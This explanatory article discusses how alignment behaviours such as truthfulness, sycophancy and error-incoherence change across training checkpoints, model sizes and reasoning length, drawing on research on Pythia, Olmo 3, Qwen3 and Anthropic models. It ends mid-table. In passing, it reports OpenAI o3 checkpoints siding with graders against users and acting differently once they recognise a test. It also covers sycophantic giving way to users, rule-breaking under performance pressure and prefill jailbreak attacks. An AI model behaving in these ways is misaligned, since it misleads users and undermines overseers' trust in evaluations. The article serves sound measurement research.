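# When within-model and cross-model trends in AI alignment disagree

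## What counts as a within-model trend, a cross-model trend and a disagreement

In Pythia, a family of language models built for research, larger models are better at following an instruction to copy a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. But Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, found that the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, starts to get worse at this task as its training continues.

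The task is small, but the pattern matters for AI alignment, the field that studies whether AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Researchers there want to know whether unwanted behaviours such as dishonesty, flattery or cheating grow or shrink as models become more capable, because many of the models they worry about do not exist yet. They can measure a within-model trend by testing one model at several points in its training or by letting it reason for longer. They can measure a cross-model trend by testing separately trained models of rising capability. If the two trends point in opposite directions, they cannot both be right about how the next model will behave.

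Psychologists have long known about this kind of reversal. People who answer test questions quickly also tend to answer them accurately, but a given person makes more mistakes when hurrying. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, use this example to warn against assuming that a pattern across people also holds within each person.

### How developers make a language model

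A language model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of the stages that follow, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data and saved copies of the model from every stage. The base model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion in a "midtraining" stage with more mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and then on a batch of long documents. After that, it was fine-tuned on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

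Reinforcement learning came last. The model attempts tasks, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Safety training uses the same methods to make a model honest, for example, or unwilling to help with crimes. Developers add it at different points in the sequence, and some research models get none.

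A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains in nearly the same way. The training recipe is everything about how a model was made except its size, including the data, objectives, order of stages and safety training.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning that a user or tester sets. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a system that enforces the budget by cutting off the reasoning at the user's limit and inserting a sentence that tells the model to answer with what it has. Other developers offer looser controls, such as the effort levels listed in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for programmers who use its Claude models. None of these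 levels guarantees that the model will reason at all on a given request. The budget therefore differs from the natural reasoning length, which is how long a model reasons at a fixed budget and varies between attempts.

### Five comparisons

Nearly all the evidence comes from five kinds of comparison. The first three rows of the table give within-model trends, and the last two give cross-model trends, called the family trend and the release trend.

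| Comparison | What varies | What stays fixed | What can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoints | Amount of text read so far | Parameter count, architecture | Mix of data from stage to stage; learning rate |
| Reinforcement-learning checkpoints | Amount of practice against graders | Parameter count, starting model | Length of reasoning; ability to recognise graders and tests |
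| Amount of reasoning | Reasoning budget or natural reasoning length | Every parameter | Difficulty of the questions; how the developer enforces the budget |
| Sizes in one family | Parameter count | Most of the recipe | Learning rate; shape of the network; different training for small sizes |
| Successive releases | Nearly everything | The test, sometimes the developer | Data, safety training, default settings |

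Most of the problems come from the last column, which has an entry even for careful designs. Pythia is the cleanest model family available. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each. But the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the parameters, differs by a factor of about eight between the smallest model and the largest.

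The Qwen3 family is much less uniform than it looks. Its two flagship models went through four stages of training after pretraining, while the six smaller ones learned mostly by distillation, imitating the outputs of larger models in the family. Any trend line from the 0.6-billion-parameter model to the 32-billion-parameter model therefore includes a change in training method somewhere above 14 billion parameters.

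Comparisons between checkpoints of one model can be confounded too. The Olmo team deliberately added instructions and samples of reasoning to the midtraining data, so a behaviour that shifts at that stage may be shifting mostly because of the new material rather than the extra training. During reinforcement learning, the model may also be getting better at recognising the experiment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, but it also shows models recognising the set-up as a test and choosing their answers accordingly.

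Varying how long a model reasons leaves its parameters unchanged, but a researcher who sorts questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point this out in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study of error-incoherence (the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts). To control for difficulty, they compare longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

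### What goes on the horizontal axis

A trend, for present purposes, is a slope. Let *r* be the rate at which a model shows some behaviour on a fixed test, and let *x* be a measure of capability. Between two points the slope is

(*r*₂ − *r*₁) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁),

and with more points it is the slope of the best-fitting line. For a within-model trend the two points are one model in two conditions; for a cross-model trend they are two models. Since a rate cannot leave the range from 0 to 100%, researchers often replace it with its log-odds, ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)), which has no such limits.

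Choosing *x* is harder because the options are less interchangeable than they look. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) allows parameter count, training compute or a capability score to stand for capability within a family. Studies of reasoning also use the number of reasoning tokens.

Parameter count is a poor measure of ability, though it is easy to look up. Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter base model beats the previous generation's 72-billion-parameter one on 10 of 15 benchmarks. How to count parameters is also debatable. Biderman and colleagues recommend excluding those that only translate tokens into and out of the network's internal code, which makes the largest Pythia model about 600 times the size of the smallest instead of about 170 times. A more serious problem for this question is that parameter count doesn't measure progress within one model. Qwen3's largest model improved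 from 70.1 to 85.1 on a mathematics competition over 170 steps of reinforcement learning, while its parameter count stayed the same.

Training compute varies in both kinds of comparison. A common approximation is 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), a set of reference models for fair comparison, uses compute as its common axis and cautions that a line between two sizes of another model family may be steep partly because the smaller model is weak.

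Models trained with the same compute can also differ in size and in the number of tokens they have seen. By the formula above, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model has used about as much compute after 170 billion tokens as the 6.9-billion-parameter model has after its full 300 billion. The two sit at about the same point on the compute axis but need not behave alike, since one is a larger model partway through training and the other is a smaller model that has finished.

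A family trend and a checkpoint trend can have slopes of opposite sign without contradicting each other, because they track different variables. A family trend shows how the rate changes with parameter count, and a checkpoint trend shows how it changes with the amount of training text. The rate can rise with one and fall with the other when each is varied with the other held fixed. Reasoning tokens are a third variable, but they measure effort spent on a question, so they can increase simply because the question is hard.

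Benchmark scores come closer to what people mean by capability, and any model or checkpoint can have one. Single benchmarks saturate quickly, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them, with 1,324 scores from 179 models, into one scale, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

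where *C* is the model's capability, *D* here is the benchmark's difficulty, α says how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Many entries carry a reasoning setting in their name ("GPT-5-high"), which is a reminder that a capability score belongs to a model as somebody ran it.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single overall score cannot capture all of a model's abilities. For example, Claude models do better than their overall score predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Two models with the same overall score can therefore have quite different abilities, and a behaviour may depend on those differences.

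A slope also applies only to the range over which it was measured. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) plots truthfulness against scores on a test of commonsense reasoning and finds that, as reasoning improves, truthfulness falls among small models and rises among large ones. For Pythia, Amin puts the turning point at 3.5 billion parameters, with an interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, whose upper end exceeds the size of the largest Pythia model. A falling slope measured on one side of such a turning point and a rising slope measured on the other could both be right.

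### When two trends disagree

Two trends disagree, in the strict sense, when they concern the same behaviour on the same test, their slopes have opposite signs, and the uncertainty interval around each slope excludes zero.

Under the condition about behaviour, opposite trends in two different alignment failures don't count as a disagreement. For example, Canale cites a comparison of two sizes of a Qwen model that handles images. From the 7-billion-parameter to the 72-billion-parameter version, reliance on shortcuts in the wording of a question fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while a visual form of sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the evidence) rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

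A difference between two model families also doesn't count as a disagreement between within-model and cross-model trends. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether models break rules when they are under pressure to hit a performance target. The larger model behaved worse than the smaller one in one family and better in another. This conflict between two cross-model trends is good evidence that size has no fixed effect on this behaviour, but it doesn't show what happens within any one model.

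Requiring two trends to have opposite signs is much stricter than requiring them to differ in steepness. Medical statisticians make the same distinction between a treatment that helps one group of patients more than another and a treatment that helps one group and harms the other. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, explain that changing the measure of effect can usually remove the first kind of difference but never the second. In a trial they discuss, ultrasound scans cut the share of infants who received hip treatment from 97% to 68% in one group and from 32% to 28% in another. The two effects do not differ significantly as ratios (P = 0.14), but they do as differences in percentage points (P < 0.001). Comparisons of steepness have the same weakness in AI, where the units of capability are arbitrary. A mistake about steepness is also less serious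 than one about sign. According to Kievit and colleagues, getting the size of an effect wrong makes a decision wrong in degree, while getting its sign wrong makes the decision wrong in kind.

The condition about intervals guards against a common error. If a behaviour clearly rises across checkpoints but shows no significant trend across model sizes, the researcher has not shown that the two trends disagree, because the size comparison may have missed one. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* makes this point about cancer drugs that seem to work in only one group of patients, and recommends testing the difference between the groups directly. Alignment studies are very prone to this error, since most of the size comparisons that Canale collected rest on two to five models.

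The two intervals may also reflect different sources of uncertainty. A few hundred test samples can be enough to measure a single checkpoint's behaviour quite precisely, but they don't show whether a second run of the same training recipe would have followed the same path. Michaelov and Bergen acknowledge that some of their eight models may have quirks that another model of the same size would lack.

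By this standard, their copying task is only a candidate for a disagreement. Across all eight models, accuracy rises with both size and training. Only the 12-billion-parameter model shows the decline, and the test for whether the effect of training depends on size is not significant (p = 0.10). They call the result possible evidence and would want to check it on larger models.

The cases that do pass have four possible explanations. Two kinds of scaling may really interact, so that the effect of one depends on the level of the other, as when further training helps a small model and harms a large one. The training recipes may differ, so that an apparent effect of capability comes from new data or new safety training. Pooling may produce the disagreement, because a single line fitted through models from different families can slope against the trend within each family. Or the two comparisons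 may have used different prompts, settings or test situations to elicit the behaviour.

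## Model size against pretraining checkpoints

Pretraining is the easiest place to look for a real interaction between two kinds of scaling, because a researcher can vary model size and amount of training while keeping the rest of the recipe nearly fixed. A disagreement is then hard to attribute to new data or a mix of model families. Michaelov and Bergen did this with Pythia, testing all eight sizes at eight checkpoints from 4 billion tokens to the full 300 billion, roughly doubling the amount of text each time.

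They used twelve tasks. Two are multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. The other ten won prizes in a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes that contest and reports how Anthropic's models performed on its tasks over the course of training.

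### The Pythia grid

For each task, Michaelov and Bergen fitted the equation

accuracy = *b*₀ + *b*₁*n* + *b*₂*d* + *b*₃*nd*,

where *n* is the logarithm of model size and *d* the logarithm of training tokens, each in standard deviations from its mean. The coefficient *b*₃ measures the interaction between the two. The table gives t-values, which are coefficients divided by their standard errors. A value beyond about 2 in either direction is usually hard to put down to chance, though the bar is somewhat higher here because there were many tests.

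| Task | What the model has to do | Size | Training | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, several true answers | Prefer true answers to misconceptions | −24.72 | −23.89 | −12.02 |
| TruthfulQA, one true answer | The same | −10.90 | −11.45 | −2.97 |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | −10.05 | −11.34 | −9.71 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | −3.20 | −9.58 | −6.37 |
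| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds and not its outcome | −4.22 | −4.69 | −2.88 |
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence exactly, mistakes included | +5.13 | +5.63 | −1.89 |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | +0.79 | −0.08 | +2.45 |

The other five tasks showed no significant effect of any kind.

On TruthfulQA, the trends across model sizes and across checkpoints agree. Larger models are less truthful, and further training makes them even less truthful, with a faster decline in larger models. *LLM360* (2023) reports a similar pattern within a single model, Amber, whose TruthfulQA score seemed to fall over 360 checkpoints while its scores on two common reasoning benchmarks climbed steadily. McKenzie and colleagues attribute such results to common misconceptions in the training text, which a model repeats more as it gets better at predicting that text.

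The number of agreements in the table is weak evidence of how often the two trends agree in general. All twelve tasks were chosen because larger models had already done worse on them. A fair sample would also include behaviours that improve with size, where a decline during training would be most surprising.

Resisting Correction is the copying task on which the 12-billion-parameter model gets worse late in training. The equation misses this decline because it fits a straight line through the model's eight checkpoints, and a straight line cannot show a rise followed by a fall. The fitted line still slopes upward, so the weak interaction term is poor evidence that no decline occurred.

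Memo Trap is more interesting than it looks in the table. The sizes and checkpoints form a complete grid, so the t-values in each row are almost proportional to the coefficients, and one can work out the fitted slope for any model. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, lies about 1.6 standard deviations below the average log size. In units of one coefficient's standard error, its slope over training is

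−11.34 − 9.71 × (−1.61) ≈ +4.3.

At the last checkpoint, about 1.3 standard deviations above the average for tokens, the slope across sizes is

−10.05 − 9.71 × 1.28 ≈ −22.5.

By the fitted equation, the smallest model gets better at Memo Trap as it trains, even though larger finished models do much worse than smaller ones. The upward slope is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, which would just pass the test for a disagreement. This is weak evidence because the calculation assumes straight lines, treats checkpoints of one run as independent observations, and uses the task most favourable to finding a disagreement out of the twelve.

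### Anthropic's models through training

The Anthropic results make the Memo Trap reversal easier to believe. McKenzie and colleagues tested a series of unreleased models, ranging from 2 million to 52 billion parameters, at 15 checkpoints each. The first checkpoint was at 33.6 million tokens, far earlier than the first in the Pythia study, and the last was at 400 billion.

A typical Memo Trap question asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", so the model has to choose "heavy" over the familiar "fonder". Accuracy falls as models get larger in nearly every series the contest examined, with only slight increases in Meta's OPT models and Google's PaLM. But during training, the smaller Anthropic models improve at the task, while the larger ones improve and then get worse.

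Two other tasks follow the same pattern. In Redefine, the prompt gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, such as setting π to 462. In Repetitive Algebra, the model solves a simple equation that follows similar ones, most of which share its answer. In the Anthropic series, the largest model does worse than the smallest on both tasks, but small models improve with training.

These three tasks are the best candidates for a disagreement in pretraining because they involve one developer and one series of models. But McKenzie and colleagues describe the shapes of the curves and don't give slopes or intervals, so none of the three strictly qualifies.

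Accuracy can change direction more than once during a single training run. On Resisting Correction, the accuracy of the 52-billion-parameter model falls, rises sharply at around a billion tokens, and falls again by the end of training. On Modus Tollens, a logic task, accuracy flips several times at every model size. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the test's design is part of the reason, because the correct answer is always "Yes" and a small shift towards "No" can change nearly every answer at once. Still, a within-model slope depends on where the researcher starts and stops measuring. Adding solved examples to the prompt also changes the shape of some trends.

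The late drop in performance on Resisting Correction appears in both Pythia's largest model and Anthropic's, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one training run. But the drop evidently doesn't begin at a fixed model size. According to Michaelov and Bergen, only the 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model shows it. The 13-billion-parameter one doesn't, even though it is slightly larger than the biggest Pythia model and was trained on 100 billion more tokens.

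### How an interaction reverses a trend

A made-up example shows how one family, trained in one way, can produce two trends with opposite signs. Suppose that

accuracy = 0.50 + 0.04*n* + 0.04*d* − 0.03*nd*,

with *n* and *d* standing for size and training tokens as before. For a model of average size, more training helps. At an average point in training, more size helps. The last term makes each less useful as the other increases.

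| Model size | Early (*d* = −1) | Middle (*d* = 0) | Late (*d* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = −1 | 39% | 46% | 53% |
| *n* = 0 | 46% | 50% | 54% |
| *n* = 1 | 53% | 54% | 55% |
| *n* = 2 | 60% | 58% | 56% |

Accuracy rises by one point per step in size when the models are compared late in training (down the last column), but falls by two points per step of training in the largest model (along the bottom row). The slope across sizes is 0.04 − 0.03*d*, which is +0.01 at *d* = 1, and the slope over training is 0.04 − 0.03*n*, which is −0.02 at *n* = 2.

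Nothing in the example depends on a change of recipe or on pooling different families.

The interaction term is symmetric, so if extra size makes training less useful, extra training makes size less useful at the same rate. Training all four models further, to *d* = 2, would turn the slope across sizes to −0.02. Larger models would be worse than smaller ones, and the family trend would agree with the decline already visible in the largest model. If the equation held that far, the decline across that model's checkpoints would have been an early sign of this reversal. Real curves bend, so this is a reason to look at those checkpoints rather than a forecasting rule.

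Real tasks could plausibly behave like this. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the Memo Trap results to competition between the instruction in the prompt and memorised text. A model has to learn to use the prompt before it can succeed, but as it memorises more quotations, it becomes more likely to produce the familiar ending instead. If large models memorise faster, they start getting worse at the task while small models are still improving.

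### Putting loss on the axis

Model size and training tokens both matter mainly because increasing either makes a model better at predicting text. The within-model and cross-model trends may disagree because they use different axes for the same kind of progress.

The usual measure of prediction is the loss, the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

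In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared checkpoints of six OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. They tested each checkpoint on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two solved examples per question. When they plotted average accuracy against perplexity, the curves for the different sizes largely overlapped, so a small model and a large one that predicted text equally well also did about equally well on the tasks.

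In their other plots, larger models did better when compared after the same number of training tokens, but smaller models, except for the very smallest, did better after the same amount of training compute. The same checkpoints can therefore support a positive effect of size, a negative one or almost none, depending on what the researcher holds fixed.

More recent work on capabilities mostly supports them. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that model size has little or no effect on how loss relates to performance on other tests when the training data are the same. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs with different model sizes and different methods of stretching limited data fall on a single curve when plotted against a measure closely related to loss.

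If a behaviour depended on loss alone, this would put a strict limit on how the two trends could disagree. Write the rate of the behaviour as *r* = *f*(*L*), where the loss *L* depends on size and training. By the chain rule,

∂*r*/∂*n* = *f*′(*L*) × ∂*L*/∂*n* and ∂*r*/∂*d* = *f*′(*L*) × ∂*L*/∂*d*.

Increasing model size and training longer both reduce the loss, so ∂*L*/∂*n* and ∂*L*/∂*d* are both negative. The two slopes must therefore have the same sign for any model at any checkpoint. Their signs can differ only if someone measures the slopes at different points on a curve that bends.

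The made-up family fails this test. At *n* = 2 and *d* = 1, the slope across sizes is positive and the slope over training is negative, so no single function of loss can produce both.

Resisting Correction might pass. Suppose accuracy first rises and then falls as loss improves. The smaller Pythia models could finish training while accuracy is still rising, and the largest could finish slightly past the peak but still more accurate than the others. Accuracy would then rise with size across finished models and fall late in the largest model's training, without any special effect of size. One could check this by finding the point in training at which the 12-billion-parameter model's loss matches that of the finished 6.9-billion-parameter model, and comparing their accuracy there. Michaelov and Bergen measured progress in tokens, so their analysis doesn't settle the question.

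Memo Trap, where accuracy falls with model size, is harder to explain with a single curve. A single curve could explain a small model that improves throughout training while the next size up has already passed the peak. It could not explain two neighbouring sizes that both improve throughout training while the larger finishes lower. If both followed the same curve, the larger model would pass the point where the smaller one stopped and keep climbing, so it would finish higher. McKenzie and colleagues also tracked progress in tokens, so this test of the single-curve explanation remains to be done.

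### Where equal loss is not enough

There are also direct counterexamples, including one from Xia and colleagues themselves. They generated text by favouring words to which the 125-million-parameter OPT model assigned a high probability and the 30-billion-parameter model did not. The results were grammatical but made little sense or had no basis in fact. Larger models assigned these texts a lower probability, including models of intermediate size that weren't used to generate them. Yet the probability assigned by the smallest model kept rising as it trained. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it rose at first and then fell.

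The family trend and the smallest model's checkpoint trend therefore go in opposite directions. All the models may pass through the same early phase, with the smallest never leaving it. But Xia and colleagues found that perplexity on these texts followed general perplexity less closely than perplexity on other generated text did. They conclude that models with equal perplexity are not entirely the same. They also warn that an average over 74 tasks can hide what happens on any one of them, which matters here because alignment researchers usually care about particular behaviours.

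Models with equal loss can also behave differently because of their training settings. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Some had similar losses but performed differently on later tasks, and a few with lower loss did worse. A similar problem affects any comparison between a large model partway through training and a small one that has finished, because the learning rate usually falls towards the end of training. The learning rate schedule was also part of the dispute over the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws.

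*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most dramatic failures. It follows the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through general pretraining and leaves out midtraining, so that every checkpoint had learned from the same shuffled mixture. In one test, a model sees a series of simple sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and must then solve a sum that breaks the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its pretraining loss looked stable throughout.

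Truthfulness fluctuated similarly. Wen and colleagues gave the models examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, then asked about surprising facts and common misconceptions. Over training, the models switched between giving true answers and giving answers that merely sounded true, with no steady improvement.

Ordinary noise probably doesn't explain the swings. The same checkpoints gave stable results on standard benchmarks, and one more step of training barely changed their answers. Averaging five neighbouring checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues suspect that simple pattern-matching and more general methods compete for limited space in the network, and that the latest batch of data determines which one the model uses. In a small experiment, they could make the model settle on either one by choosing the data for further training.

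Safety scores also showed these swings. Wen and colleagues applied the same later training to checkpoints from 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, then tested both with attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the later one 21%. Someone who tested only those two would conclude that pretraining makes the model less safe, when the drop may have been one of these swings.

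In the Olmo family, the trend across model sizes is positive and steadier than the trend across checkpoints. The larger model used the more general method more often, while the smaller one stayed near zero on some tasks throughout pretraining. By contrast, the sign of a trend between two nearby checkpoints can be almost arbitrary. This weakens the evidence from Resisting Correction, where the late decline in the largest Pythia model rests on only a few widely spaced checkpoints.

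### More checkpoints, and what they measure

Testing more checkpoints helps, but a dense series can still be noisy, partly because of which questions are used. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) scored six models on six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, at 61 to 94 checkpoints each. For each model and benchmark, it compared the total size of all the rises and falls in the score with the net change from the first checkpoint to the last. With 500 randomly chosen questions per benchmark, the total movement averaged about 10 times the net change. Choosing questions to suit each checkpoint's ability cut this to about 5 times. When the net change on a benchmark is small, even a real trend will be difficult to see.

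*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) is the broadest recent study of an alignment behaviour across checkpoints, covering 741 checkpoints from 30 open training histories. Huang and Cai give the model a short moral story and write its first verdict themselves. The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark. Their score is the share of verdicts the model abandons after disagreement minus the share it abandons after a neutral remark, which controls for models that change their verdicts anyway.

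In the three training histories described in most detail, pretraining on more text had little steady effect on how much the models gave way to users. The 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model gave way from its first measured checkpoint and showed no lasting trend across 53 checkpoints. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model stayed between 8 and 26 percentage points through pretraining, then rose from 10 to 27 when its developers fine-tuned it on example answers. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model rose from 24 to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when its training data began to include instructions.

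Huang and Cai caution that data, objectives, training time and size all change together across their models, so they can identify when sycophancy rises but not why. Their results still cast doubt on using a simple "more training" axis for this behaviour. A line through all the Olmo checkpoints would slope steeply upward, but most of that slope would come from one change in the data.

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), a study of 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, finds that the effect of instruction tuning on sycophancy depends on model size. Instruction tuning usually makes a large model more robust to pressure than its base version, but it can make a small model less robust. The paper treats a model as giving up a true answer when the pressure in the prompt exceeds its truth margin, meaning how strongly it favoured the truth to begin with. Among instruction-tuned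 models, larger ones have wider margins and react less to pressure.

In a small model, the behaviour can therefore decrease from the base to the tuned version even though it increases across tuned models. This is the kind of sign change the made-up equation produces, and it occurs in a behaviour that matters for alignment. But instruction tuning introduces new data and a new objective along with the extra training, so part of this interaction is due to those changes.

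## Model size against length of reasoning

A developer can often improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, but this doesn't necessarily affect a behaviour in the same way as building a larger model. Hägele and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the two. They wanted to know how very capable AI systems will fail. Such a system might consistently pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, or it might be a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal.

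To tell these apart, they give a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the separate attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

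The score for a whole test is the total variance across all the questions divided by the total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes are entirely inconsistent. Statisticians usually measure variance by training a model several times. Here the model stays the same, and the variation comes from randomness in how it generates text and from changes to the examples in the prompt.

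Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its total error is 0.40, and its error-incoherence, the share of that error due to variance, is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. A larger model has a squared bias of 0.08 and a variance of 0.07. Its total error is lower, at 0.15, but its error-incoherence is higher, at 0.07/0.15, or about 0.47.

An online critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects to measuring incoherence as variance's share of error. By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever went wrong, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's co-authors, replied that having a model with those numbers would be a much better position to be in, and that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.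 The objection still matters for interpreting trends, because a rising share does not mean that a model has become more erratic. In the example above, error-incoherence nearly doubles although variance falls by 30%.

### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge), and SWE-bench, in which a model fixes bugs in real software. They also asked safety questions, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected.

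Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question. On the multiple-choice tests, it made three attempts with each of ten different sets of examples in the prompt. On SWE-bench, it attempted all 500 tasks 30 times.

| What increases | Models | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural reasoning length | All | Rises clearly |
| Reasoning budget | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini | Falls slightly, except in Claude Sonnet 4 |
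| Model size, easy questions | Qwen3 | Falls |
| Model size, hardest questions | Qwen3 | Stays level or rises, with a lot of noise |

Reasoning length also predicts error-incoherence better than model size does. On GPQA, the curve of error-incoherence against reasoning length is nearly the same for Qwen3 models of every size, even though the larger ones answer more accurately. Larger Qwen3 models reason for about as long as small ones, so size doesn't simply act by changing length.

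Whether the within-model and cross-model trends disagree therefore depends on which trends a researcher compares. On easy questions, error-incoherence falls with model size and rises with natural reasoning length. On the hardest questions, it rises with both, if it changes at all. A larger reasoning budget and a larger model may have opposite effects on hard questions, but this is weaker evidence of a disagreement because the budget and size results come from different models.

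The trends did agree in an artificial test. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps and with network size, because bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. But these networks had a single, perfectly specified goal. Hägele and colleagues warn that if developers train a model on a badly specified goal, bias could come to dominate its errors as it becomes more capable.

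### Why size has different effects on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by difficulty, which they measured by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about each. As model size increases, bias shrinks at a similar rate in every group of questions. Variance shrinks much more slowly on the hard questions, so it makes up a growing share of the error there.

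Some of this pattern could come from the arithmetic of the measure. Take a question with two options that a model answers correctly with probability *p*. One of the study's versions of the measure, based on squared differences between the model's answer and the correct one, gives

bias² = 2(1 − *p*)² and variance = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

These add up to 2(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence on that question is *p*. If a small model gets a hard question right 10% of the time and a large one 40% of the time, error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The larger model is less consistent only because the small one is almost always wrong. With four options, the value also depends on how the wrong answers are spread, but it still rises with accuracy if that spread stays the same.

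The same arithmetic can make error-incoherence fall on a set of easy questions. A model that gets each of ten questions right 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9. A model that always gets nine right and the tenth wrong has the same average accuracy but an error-incoherence of 0. If larger models stop making occasional mistakes but still get a few questions wrong every time, they will look more coherent.

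This makes the rise on hard questions less surprising, and less worrying than the phrase "more incoherent" suggests. The result still holds, because a model that sometimes gets the right answer gives any particular wrong answer less consistently.

The size trend itself also calls for caution, for two reasons. First, the training recipe changes between the smaller and larger Qwen3 models. Second, the researchers used the largest model's reasoning length to decide which questions were hard. That could put questions this particular model struggled with into the hardest group and exaggerate its error-incoherence there, though the problem is limited because reasoning lengths are strongly correlated across models.

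The study also repeats the analysis on two model families without built-in reasoning, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, by prompting them to reason step by step. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tends to rise with size in Gemma 3, as it does in Qwen3, but not in Llama 3.

### Natural length and reasoning budget

The two within-model trends are harder to reconcile. Models' errors were less consistent when they reasoned for longer, but a larger reasoning budget made errors slightly more consistent in most of the models tested.

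Question difficulty could be part of the answer, since the study's main chart sorts questions by their average reasoning length. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, focuses on this chart and argues that the experiments don't rule out conclusions other than the paper's.

But question difficulty can't fully explain the link between longer reasoning and error-incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues split a model's attempts at each question at the median length, error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. This held on GPQA for both the commercial models and Qwen3, and on SWE-bench when they split attempts by the number of actions taken. The difference was much larger than the effect of changing the reasoning budget.

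However, attempts at the same question can also go differently. The model may find a good method immediately, or it may run into a contradiction and start again. Sorting by length selects the attempts in which the model struggled, so length may be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. Setting a budget, by contrast, is an intervention that applies to every attempt, whether or not it would have gone badly.

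Both results can be true. Suppose, for example, that a model tries the same question many times and has difficulty on only some of the attempts.

| Budget | Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Average length | Chance of an unusual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Smooth | 70% | 1,000 tokens | 5% |
| Small | Troubled | 30% | 3,000 tokens | 60% |
| Large | Smooth | 80% | 2,000 tokens | 5% |
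| Large | Troubled | 20% | 6,000 tokens | 60% |

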